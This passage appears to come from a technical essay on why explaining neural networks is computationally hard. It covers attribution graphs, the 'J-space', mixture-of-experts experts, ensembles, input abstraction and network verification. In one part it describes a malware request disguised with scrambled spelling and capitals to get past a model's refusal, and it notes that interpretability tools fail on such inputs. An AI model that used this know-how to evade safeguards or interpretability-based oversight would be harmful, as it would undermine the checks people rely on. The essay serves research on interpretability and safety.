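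Like the perceptron in the section on depth, this model is linear, so one only has to take the largest contributions first. That calculation is quick with 235 sources or 235,000, so it doesn't require a small number of active features.

But this is only one step of the graph. Explaining the whole answer means choosing features along several steps, which is hard even if every step is linear. Suppose there are two groups of people, with one feature for each person. Each feature in the first group has the value 1 and passes it to the features of that person's acquaintances in the second group. Those features add up what they receive and pass the total to the output. If we keep only some of the features, the output is the number of pairs of acquaintances, one from each group, whose features we kept. With six features, the output can reach 9 only if we keep three people from each group and all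 three in one group know all three in the other. Finding k people in each group such that everyone chosen from one knows everyone chosen from the other is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard with k as the parameter. The same is true of finding a smallest set of features that explains an answer through two linear steps.

Real attribution graphs are even harder, because removing one feature can push another below its threshold. The substitute model is itself a neural network, and the earlier hardness results apply to networks of this general kind.

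Pruning avoids the problem by giving each node a separate score. Ameisen and colleagues replace the edge strengths with their absolute values and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Inverting one matrix gives every node's influence on the output in polynomial time. But the most influential nodes need not form a smallest sufficient set, or even a sufficient one. Because the method takes absolute values, two features that cancel each other out can both look important.

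The graphs are tractable because they score nodes one at a time in a partly linear substitute for the model, built for a single prompt. They can't provide a sufficient reason in terms of input tokens, because changing the tokens outside that reason would change the attention patterns, the error nodes and the set of active features, and the graph would no longer apply.

### How large and how useful are they?

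Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues can usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the graph's completeness. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, stronger pruning gave the following results.

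| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Someone still has to interpret and group the features.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is the developers' own judgement of their method on a 2024 model, and it may not hold for current models or better transcoders. But a safety argument would need much better coverage of the prompts that matter.

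### What error nodes and fixed attention hide

An error node influences other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced it. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, 37% traced back to the input tokens.

Errors may be most common on the prompts that most need explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unlike ordinary text. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual in this way, so a low average error is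 weak evidence that the transcoder does well on them.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that it copied the letter from the option it had marked as correct. It doesn't show how the model chose that option, because much of that choice is computed in the attention patterns. One could attribute attention to pairs of features, one at each position, but with 235 active features per position, there are 55,225 feature pairs to consider for every two positions.

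The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can be important. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally active, and features for familiar names suppress them. To understand why the model makes up an answer about a person it doesn't know, one needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. A search for features that would have changed the answer if they had been active has to cover all 30 million features, not just the 235 active ones. At a thousand runs a second, testing them one at a time would take over eight hours, and testing all pairs would take about 14,000 years. Ameisen and colleagues narrow the search by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and considering only features active on at least one of them. This works only if one already has a good idea of which prompts to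 compare.

### Is there a right set of features?

As dictionaries grow, general features tend to split into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Sometimes a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs, so the general feature comes to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Splitting doesn't necessarily increase the number of active features, since only one of the specific versions may be active at a time, but it makes explanations that cover many prompts longer.

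A smaller dictionary would have more general features but capture less of the model. Grouping features by hand recovers some generality, but it is slow and probably loses information. Another option is a Matryoshka dictionary, in which the first features must give a usable reconstruction on their own and later ones add detail. McDougall and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders this way, but they list whether it resolves splitting as an open question.

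If the features depend on the size of the dictionary, it's doubtful that any one dictionary contains the model's real units. Some properties may not divide naturally into separate features. A model that tracks the length of a line could represent it as a position along a curve, which a dictionary could cover with ten features or a hundred. Gao and colleagues object more generally that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose.

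Penalising active features can distort an explanation. Suppose one layer computes A and the next uses A to compute B, so the two are always active together. Separate dictionaries for the two layers need two active features, but a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that writes to both layers. The penalty favours the single feature, and the step from A to B disappears from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar with a prompt that relates Zagreb and Croatia to Copenhagen. Transcoders for separate layers gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph would be unfaithful if the original model also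 uses this loop.

They answer such worries mainly by testing the graphs against the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature, which is good support for using the graphs to form hypotheses. When they made the same change to the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the size of the effects became less accurate as dictionaries got larger. So a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one, but a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful graph.

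### A workspace of about 25 directions

One way to avoid choosing a dictionary size is to use the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find a direction for each vocabulary token at each layer that represents the model's readiness to say that token, now or later. A small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at t and at later positions t′. They average this effect over positions and a thousand texts,

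J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

and multiply the result by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for tokens. Each row of the product is one token's direction. They call the activations that a few of these directions can express in combination the J-space.

One way to measure how much the J-space holds is to approximate the activations with more and more of its directions until adding another helps no more than adding a random direction. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happens at a median of about 25 directions in layers from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. These directions account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

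This small part has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" is active although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5. In another experiment, they split the representation of the intermediate concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they kept the outside change from re-entering the J-space.

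Twenty-five directions are few enough for some exact searches. They form 53,130 sets of five and about 34 million subsets in all, and testing every subset would take around nine hours at a thousand runs a second. But that covers only one position in one layer. Two positions with 25 different directions each have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so the method is practical only if one knows which position and layer to search. The directions also overlap, so more than one set of them can describe the same activations.

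It is also unclear what the figure of 25 counts, since several directions can represent a single idea. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read long lists of words and checked which of them appeared among the 25 top-ranked tokens. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared at any one time when all layers were counted together, and only one or two appeared in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared after the model had read the first few, including many it had not yet read. The model was probably representing the category rather than each word separately. This is evidence of a limited capacity for unrelated ideas, but not of a fixed number of slots that an algorithm could rely on. To use this capacity as a structural parameter, one would also need to know whether it stays the same in larger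 models.

According to Anthropic, the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with a Spanish passage, swapping the model's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

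## Does using a few experts at a time make a model easier to explain?

Unlike the number of active features, which depends on a dictionary that researchers train afterwards, the number of experts used per token is part of the model itself. It is small, between 6 and 16 per layer in the open models described at the start, not counting shared experts. The nearest thing theorists have studied is an ensemble, a group of models that vote. A small number of voters makes an ensemble tractable to explain only if the voters are simple, but the experts in a language model are neural networks, and they don't really vote. The small number does give researchers a short list of experts to test, once they have run the model and seen which ones the router chose.

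### When the members vote

The bank's rule can be a vote among three tiny decision trees. One votes yes if the applicant owns a house, another votes yes if she has both a job and a guarantor, and the last always votes yes. Approval needs two yes votes, so the bank approves exactly the applicants who own a house or have both a job and a guarantor.

This construction works for any list of conditions joined by "or". With 1,000 conditions on three features each, we need 1,000 trees with four leaves and 999 trees that always vote yes. The majority votes yes exactly when at least one condition holds. The decision sets described earlier follow the same rule, so explaining the vote is hard even though every tree is simple. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions they study remain intractable even when the ensemble's members have constant size, whether those members are trees, linear models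 or neural networks.

Limiting the number of trees helps more than limiting their size. Ordyniak and colleagues merge the trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the merged tree, and so on. Each path then passes through one leaf of every original tree, and the final leaf gets the majority label of those leaves. If k trees have at most m leaves each, the merged tree has at most mᵏ leaves, and the fast methods for single trees apply to it. Ten trees with 8 leaves each give up to about 10⁹ leaves, which is manageable, but 100 such trees give up to about 10⁹⁰.

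The method is therefore in XP when only k is the parameter, and fixed-parameter tractable if m is also bounded. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones. A hundred trees with 8 leaves each have 800 leaves in total, as do two trees with 400 each, but the two large trees merge into one with at most 160,000 leaves.

The exponent probably has to grow with the number of trees. Suppose we want to choose one person from each of four groups so that all four know one another. Yes-or-no features can encode whom we choose from each group. For each of the six pairs of groups, one tree votes yes if the two people chosen know each other. Five more trees always vote no, so a majority of the eleven trees votes yes only if all six pair trees do. The ensemble therefore outputs 1 on some input exactly when a suitable choice exists. With k groups, the number of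 trees depends only on k, and the choosing problem is W[1]-hard in k.

Linear models, which are perceptrons like the one in the section on depth, are much harder to explain in combination. Suppose each yes-or-no feature determines whether a particular number is included in a total. One perceptron outputs yes if the total is at least T, and another outputs yes if it is at most T. Each is easy to explain alone. But if the combined model outputs yes only when both perceptrons do, it tests whether the total is exactly T. Deciding whether any input gets a yes then means deciding whether some of the numbers add up to T, which is NP-hard.

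The table gives the results with the number of members, k, as the parameter.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | XP, probably not FPT | hard at k = 2 | hard at k = 1 |
| What is the smallest contrastive explanation? | XP, probably not FPT | hard at k = 2 | hard at k = 1 |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard at k = 1 | hard at k = 2 | hard at k = 1 |
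| How many fillings preserve the output? | XP, probably not FPT | hard at k = 1 | hard at k = 1 |
| What are the SHAP values? | XP, probably not FPT | hard at k = 1 | hard at k = 1 |

The entries for smallest sufficient reasons leave out a practical difference between trees and linear models. For a fixed number of trees, Bassan and colleagues first list all minimal contrastive explanations in polynomial time, then look for the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. The second step is a single NP problem, which a SAT solver can often handle. For five linear models, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and a method that uses a SAT solver may need to call it exponentially many times.

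The entries for linear models also depend on precision, because the problem of reaching a total T is hard only when the numbers have many digits. The perceptron with small integer weights in the section on depth had at most 15,001 possible totals, so a table of all the pairs of totals for two such perceptrons is feasible, at about 225 million entries. The table for three has up to 3.4 trillion entries, so with small weights the problems are in XP rather than already hard with two perceptrons.

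For neural networks, the number of members in an ensemble doesn't change the complexity class of explaining it. Placing the members side by side and adding units that count their votes produces a single larger network. Bassan and colleagues use this to show that networks can't have the kind of gap they find for trees. But a single network is already hard to explain, so reducing an ensemble from ten networks to one doesn't make explanation tractable.

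### What counts as a member in a language model?

The closest match to a true ensemble is to run the same model several times on one question and return the most common answer. But each member of this ensemble is a full language model, so explanation is already intractable at k = 1. Pooling the answers makes the result more reliable but doesn't make any of the runs easier to explain.

Attention heads are a weaker match. Each attention part contains several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights and adds its result to the token's list of numbers. Every head runs on every token, and none produces an answer that could count as a vote.

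Experts differ from voters too. For a token with list x, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the output of a mixture-of-experts layer as

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert that the router doesn't choose. In a vote, all members judge the same input and the majority wins. Here the router picks the members to suit the input, and the layer adds up long lists of numbers in which one expert can cancel part of what another contributes. The sum then changes what the next layer's router receives, and that router makes a new choice from a different set of experts.

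A router that picks 8 of 256 experts has about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ possible choices for one token in one layer. For Kimi K3, which picks 16 of 896, the number is about 7 × 10³³. A model that picks 8 of 256 experts in each of sixty layers has about 10⁸⁷⁷ possible combinations for one token.

These routing patterns resemble the leaf combinations of merged trees, except that a routing pattern selects a smaller network that still needs explaining, while a leaf already contains an answer. Using only one expert per token wouldn't solve this. If all the experts in a layer have identical weights, the choice of expert doesn't matter and the layer is an ordinary dense one. Models with one active expert therefore include all dense networks, so the general hardness results apply even when the number of active experts is fixed at one.

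### Is there less superposition inside experts?

Experts might still be easier for people to understand. An expert processes only the tokens routed to it, rather than every token as a dense layer does, so it may represent fewer unrelated properties in overlapping directions.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this idea on toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the mixtures divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 1, 2 or 5 active at a time. Superposition fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network reconstructed the features better at every level of feature sparsity because superposition let it store more of them, but the gap narrowed with more experts.

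Routing doesn't automatically remove superposition. In another test with 100 toy models of ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent any feature without superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe how to remove it completely by giving every combination of active features its own expert, but with 100 features and five active at once, that takes about 75 million experts.

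For real language models, the best evidence that experts make a model easier to explain comes from Herbst and colleagues. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX and code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers to detect it from between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model probably represents the concept cleanly. Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as larger groups, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. Models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time had cleaner neurons.

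Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion at a time, did better than the dense 7-billion-parameter OLMo. But the study's design favours experts in other ways. The researchers took the best neuron from any expert in any layer and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done part of the sorting. The result is good evidence that these models contain clean neurons, but weaker evidence that a typical expert neuron is clean.

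### Does each expert have one job?

If each expert did one describable thing, listing the active experts would be an explanation. To test this, Herbst and colleagues gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert contributed most to the token's list, along with the words it promoted, and asked for a one-sentence label. One OLMoE expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX. They then had a language model use the label to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalizes both missed passages and false alarms. Labelling all 20 passages as active would score 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Labels for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the sparsest routing, often exceeded 0.9.

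They also wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For a label about fixed phrases, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", and the expert should become active on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. Since OLMoE uses eight experts per token in each layer, this shows little more than that the router chose the right expert. The control sentences are more informative, because the expert wasn't active at all in 80% of them.

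Other findings suggest that one label rarely covers everything an expert does. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 learned features that best predict when a router will choose a given expert. These features fell into many unrelated groups, whereas they would have related meanings if the expert had a single domain. Predictions of the routing also generally got worse when fewer features per token were available. Both sets of findings can hold if an expert has its largest effect in one kind of passage but also receives many other tokens, which a label based on the 20 strongest passages would miss.

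Some experts are also active on almost any subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on exam questions from many fields and found that a small group of experts received most of the routing weight in every field. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts supplied specialised knowledge. So each layer probably uses far fewer than 10¹⁴ combinations of experts in practice, but knowing that one of the common experts was active reveals little about a particular answer. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect routing to follow human categories unless the model is trained to do so.

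In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking at neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron by how much it adds to the token's list, including the routing weight, and took the top 6.25% in each layer for texts in areas such as mathematics, medicine and code. Across six models, two samples from the same area shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different areas shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected for random sets.

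The specialised neurons were concentrated in certain experts. Between 13% and 23% of experts had significantly more than their share of the neurons selected for only one area. Together these experts held 66% to 83% of such neurons, and the rest were scattered among other experts. An explanation in terms of whole experts would therefore leave out part of the specialised computation and include neurons that serve other subjects.

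The ranking of neurons by importance also kept changing during pretraining, while the ranking of experts looked comparatively stable. An expert can therefore stay important while the relative importance of its neurons changes. Later training to make the model an assistant barely changed the ranking of neurons.

### Adding the outputs together

A layer adds its experts' outputs together, so the result can be hard to read even when the neurons inside each expert are clean. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which each expert reads the whole list but writes to only one number in it, so that two experts in the same layer can never overwrite each other. They trained small models with 19 layers and a width of 768, using 38 of 768 experts per token in both kinds of mixture. A language model then described what each number in a layer's output responds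 to, and each description was scored by how much better it fit new passages than a description of some other number did.

| Model | Readability of the layer's output | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| Separate outputs | 0.523 | 2.417 |

The standard mixture had the least readable output, worse than the dense model's. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who studied neurons before the addition. The features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model scored 0.489, slightly less readable than the separate outputs. But the design with separate outputs kept only about 15% of the standard mixture's improvement in loss over the dense model, so developers have a strong reason not to adopt it. Mankash and colleagues scored one trained model of each kind, all with fewer than 400 million parameters.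 Larger models with fewer, bigger experts may behave differently.

### What can one compute once the routing is known?

Running the model on a prompt shows which experts are active, without extra computation. The active experts for one token in one layer can then serve as the small named set of units from the section on circuits. Testing every subset to find the smallest one that preserves the answer takes 256 runs with 8 active experts. With 16, it takes 65,536 runs, or about a minute at a thousand runs a second. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many experts the layer contains.

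Covering the whole model is harder, because the active experts add up across layers. A model with 60 layers and 8 active experts in each uses 480 for one token, which is far too many to try every subset. Trying every set of three takes about five hours for one token and about seven months for a ten-token prompt, which has 4,800 active experts.

Switching off an expert in an early layer can also change which experts later routers select. Rerunning those routers shows how the real model responds, but it can activate experts that were not on the original list. Holding the routing fixed keeps the list valid, but the test then describes an altered model, as happens when attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

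Even if a search identifies a few relevant experts, each one is a network that is itself hard to explain. A label may suggest what an expert does, but Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative and testing them by removing experts and trying unusual inputs. They also advise against relying on interpretability alone as a safety guarantee.

Knowing the routing helps least with finding sufficient reasons in terms of the prompt, because changing the tokens outside the reason can change the routing. A weaker guarantee could cover only inputs with the same routing. If the router's scores are linear in the token's list, it selects a particular 8 of 256 experts exactly when the list satisfies 8 × 248 = 1,984 linear inequalities, one for each pair of a selected and an unselected expert. Within these limits the layer behaves like a much smaller network. But the guarantee would not cover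 a prompt that sends even one token to a different expert, and an attacker could write such a prompt.

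## Can inputs be described in fewer, larger pieces?

A 1,000-token prompt has far too many possible versions to try, but the same text may have only 20 paragraphs. Input abstraction uses larger units like these as features. We can group tokens into sentences, paragraphs or documents, and pixels into regions. We can also replace raw inputs with named concepts, as when the bank's model takes "has a steady job" as input instead of a stack of payslips.

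If each piece of the input is either present or absent, questions about input features are fixed-parameter tractable with the number of pieces as the parameter. This holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, because the questions can be answered by running the model on every combination of pieces. The resulting explanations are exact, but they describe only the effect of removing whole pieces.

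### Trying every set of paragraphs

Suppose a language model answers a question about a text of 20 paragraphs. We can keep or remove each paragraph, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of the text. We run the model on all of them, with any randomness switched off, and record whether each answer matches the one for the full text.

A set of paragraphs is a sufficient reason if the answer stays the same whichever of the other paragraphs we remove. It is not enough for the set to produce the answer alone. Suppose three of the paragraphs are messages:

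- A: "The launch is on Friday."
- B: "Correction: the launch is on Monday."
- C: "Please ignore the correction."

Given A, B and C, the model answers "Friday". It also answers "Friday" given only A, but it answers "Monday" given A and B, so A isn't a sufficient reason. A and C together are sufficient, because the model then answers "Friday" with or without B.

To find all the sufficient sets, we start from the full text and work down to smaller sets. A set is sufficient exactly when the model gives the original answer on that set alone and every set made by adding one missing paragraph is already marked as sufficient. This takes at most 20 look-ups for each of the million sets, or about 21 million in total, which is far less computation than the model runs require. The smallest marked set is the smallest sufficient reason. The same table gives the smallest contrastive explanation, and the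 exact SHAP value of every paragraph if absent paragraphs count as removed.

The number of runs doubles with every extra piece.

| Pieces | Runs | Time at a thousand runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

A thousand runs a second is an optimistic estimate for long texts. If each paragraph has 100 tokens, the versions of the 20-paragraph text contain about a billion tokens. Versions that begin with the same paragraphs can share the computation for that opening, because the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Sharing reduces the number of tokens to process to about 105 million, plus the question at the end of each version.

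Dividing a full context of a million tokens into 20 pieces makes each one 50,000 tokens long, the length of a short book. One could find the piece responsible for the answer, split it into 20 parts and repeat, narrowing the search to passages of 2,500 tokens and then 125. But this works only if the answer depends on a single piece in each round, and the later rounds don't test the effect of removing text outside the chosen piece.

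With 100 sentences, there are too many sets to try them all, but we can still test a proposed sufficient set by randomly removing other sentences and using the sampling bound from the section on short explanations.

### What the guarantee covers

The exact result covers only the 1,048,576 versions we ran, so it doesn't cover a text in which someone rewords a paragraph. If each paragraph could be kept, removed or replaced with one alternative wording, there would be 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion, which would take 40 days to run at the same speed. Even then, someone trying to manipulate the model could use wordings we never tried.

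The result also depends on what replaces a removed paragraph, as it does with tokens. Deleting the paragraph joins its neighbours, a note that text is missing may make the model more cautious, and unrelated text may mislead it. Testing each option takes a separate set of a million runs.

Larger pieces also make sufficiency a weaker claim. If messages B and C are two sentences of one paragraph, the model answers "Friday" whether we keep or remove that paragraph, so A alone is a sufficient reason at the level of paragraphs. But deleting only the sentence "Please ignore the correction" changes the answer to "Monday", so A alone is not sufficient at the level of sentences. Contrastive explanations carry over better to smaller pieces. If removing two paragraphs changes the answer, so does removing all their sentences, although removing fewer might be enough.

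We have to try so many sets because the pieces interact. If each piece contributed to the output independently, even a thousand pieces would be manageable. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* shows this for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. Its algorithm bounds how far each feature can push the output towards a different answer, sorts the features by that bound, and then binary-searches the sorted list for the smallest sufficient reason. This takes about ten checks for 1,000 features. Nothing similar works for the three messages, because the effect of B depends on whether C is present.

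Describing inputs in a few pieces doesn't make circuits easy to find either. The crowd network in the section on circuits has a single input unit, and finding its small circuits is still W[1]-hard. With few yes-or-no inputs, it is feasible to check a proposed circuit on every combination of their values, but someone still has to choose which of the model's units belong in the circuit.

### When inputs are real numbers

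Trying every combination works for paragraphs because each has only two states. Income or pixel brightness can take any value in a range, so even one such feature has too many values to list. Checking a sufficient reason then becomes a case of network verification, which means checking whether a network's output stays within allowed limits for every input in some region.

For networks whose units compute max(0, ·) of a weighted sum, the maximum output can still be found by a finite method. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer is active on one side of a line and inactive on the other, and these lines divide the plane into regions. If the network has one hidden layer, its output is linear within each region, so the maximum there is easy to compute. With d inputs and n units, there are on the order of nᵈ regions to check. The table gives the largest possible number of regions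 for a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Free inputs | Combinations of yes-or-no values | Linear regions with real values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 8 | 167 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ |

Since d is in the exponent of n, the method shows that verification is in XP but not that it is in FPT. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that d probably has to be in the exponent. They studied a simple verification question, whether any input makes the output positive. If none does, and the bank approves only when the output is positive, the bank always refuses, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for every refusal.

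With d as the parameter, the question is W[1]-hard for one hidden layer and W[h]-hard for h hidden layers, so the presumed difficulty rises with depth. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, checking all the regions is essentially the best possible method. Estimating the maximum output within any constant factor is also hard.

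A single real-valued input is enough to make the question NP-hard if the network can have many layers, because one number can then take the place of many yes-or-no inputs. For example, two units can compute max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further layer of this kind doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so 60 layers produce about 10¹⁸ of them.

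Some questions about shallow networks are easier, such as whether a layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs and so loses information. For a layer with d inputs and n units, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes a method that takes on the order of nᵈ steps, or 10¹⁵ for five inputs and 1,000 units. Froese and colleagues cite a better algorithm that takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial in the network's size, and (d + 1)ᵈ is only 7,776 for five inputs. But they also prove that, under standard assumptions, the question is no longer fixed-parameter tractable for networks with two or more hidden layers.

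These results limit the gain from describing a prompt in fewer pieces. Kimi K3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, so even a text with a single piece has thousands of real-valued inputs if that piece can vary freely in that space. The number of pieces is a useful parameter only if each piece has few possible states.

### Merging units instead of inputs

Another form of abstraction simplifies the network instead of the input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses it to speed up the search for explanations that a verifier can prove sufficient. The algorithm first merges hidden units that behave alike on the allowed inputs, until about 10% of the units remain. For each score, the merged network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. The algorithm then tries to drop each pixel from the explanation.

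1. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the pixel can go. The proof also holds for the original network.
2. If the ranges overlap, the algorithm looks for an input that seems to change the prediction and runs the original network on it. If the prediction really changes, the pixel has to stay.
3. If it doesn't change, the merging was too coarse. The algorithm splits some of the merged units, so that the network has another 10% of the original units, and tries again.

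In a simplified example from the paper, fixing two of three features gives the predicted class a score between 31 and 59 and the other class a score between 12 and 28, so the two features are sufficient. Fixing only one feature gives ranges of 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap and so don't show whether that feature is sufficient. Splitting some units narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that the one feature is sufficient.

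The experiments used three small image classifiers. The one for handwritten digits has seven hidden layers of 200 units. The table compares average results with and without merging. Explanation sizes are those reached within time limits of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for photos and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Pixels | Seconds to finish, original network | Seconds to finish, with merging | Pixels in explanation, original network | Pixels in explanation, with merging |
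|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| Photos | 1,024 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

Merging roughly halved the time, but explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours. The guarantees also cover only changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel value, or 0.001 for photos. For digits, reducing this limit from 0.012 to 0.007 shrank the average explanation from 219 pixels to 59, so an explanation may be short only because the allowed changes were small. In a small language experiment, merging reduced the time from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, but that experiment changed a numerical encoding of the sentence rather than its words.

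The only grouping of inputs treated a pixel's three colour values as one piece, which reduced 3,072 features to 1,024. Larger regions would mean fewer checks, but each check would remain hard. If a traffic sign were divided into 20 regions, finding the smallest sufficient set could take a million calls to the verifier in the worst case. At 16 seconds each, about the average for the traffic-sign network with little merging, the calls would take more than six months. Running the classifier with regions removed would be far quicker but would prove nothing about smaller changes to the regions.

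### Models that select what they read

Some language models already restrict how much of the input they use at each step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a form of sparse attention in which each token draws on only 2,048 earlier tokens instead of all of them. A small component called an indexer chooses them by giving each earlier position s a score for the current position t,

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ),

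where the weights wₜⱼ and queries qₜⱼ come from the current token and the key kₛ from the earlier one. The model keeps the 2,048 positions with the highest scores and computes attention over those alone. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous version of the model, which used full attention. Unlike weight-sparse training, this restriction saves money, so developers have a commercial reason to keep the number small.

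*IndexCache* (2026) notes that the indexer still has to score every preceding token at every layer. *AttentionIndex* (2026) treats this exhaustive selection as the standard that faster methods approximate, and measures how many of its top-scoring entries they recover.

For a single layer, the selected tokens do have a property much like sufficiency. Each score depends only on the two positions it compares, so if we hold the results of earlier layers fixed and delete any unselected tokens, the selection and the layer's output stay the same. As with the paragraphs, this guarantee covers only deletion. If we change an unselected token instead, its score may rise enough to displace a selected one.

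This property doesn't extend to the whole model. Each of the 2,048 selected positions has drawn on up to 2,048 others in the layer before, so two layers can combine information from up to 4.2 million positions, more than the full context of any model in the opening table. Deleting a token from the prompt also changes what earlier layers compute for every position that used it. Even in one layer, 2,048 tokens have about 10⁶¹⁶ subsets, too many to search.

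Later DeepSeek models combine selection with larger pieces. *DeepSeek-V4* describes some layers that compress each group of tokens into one entry and then select among the entries. Other layers compress much more heavily and read every entry. In V4-Flash, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers select 512 entries and 20 layers read the whole context compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens of context, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries at every step. The compression is meant for efficiency, and nothing ensures that the pieces match sentences or topics.

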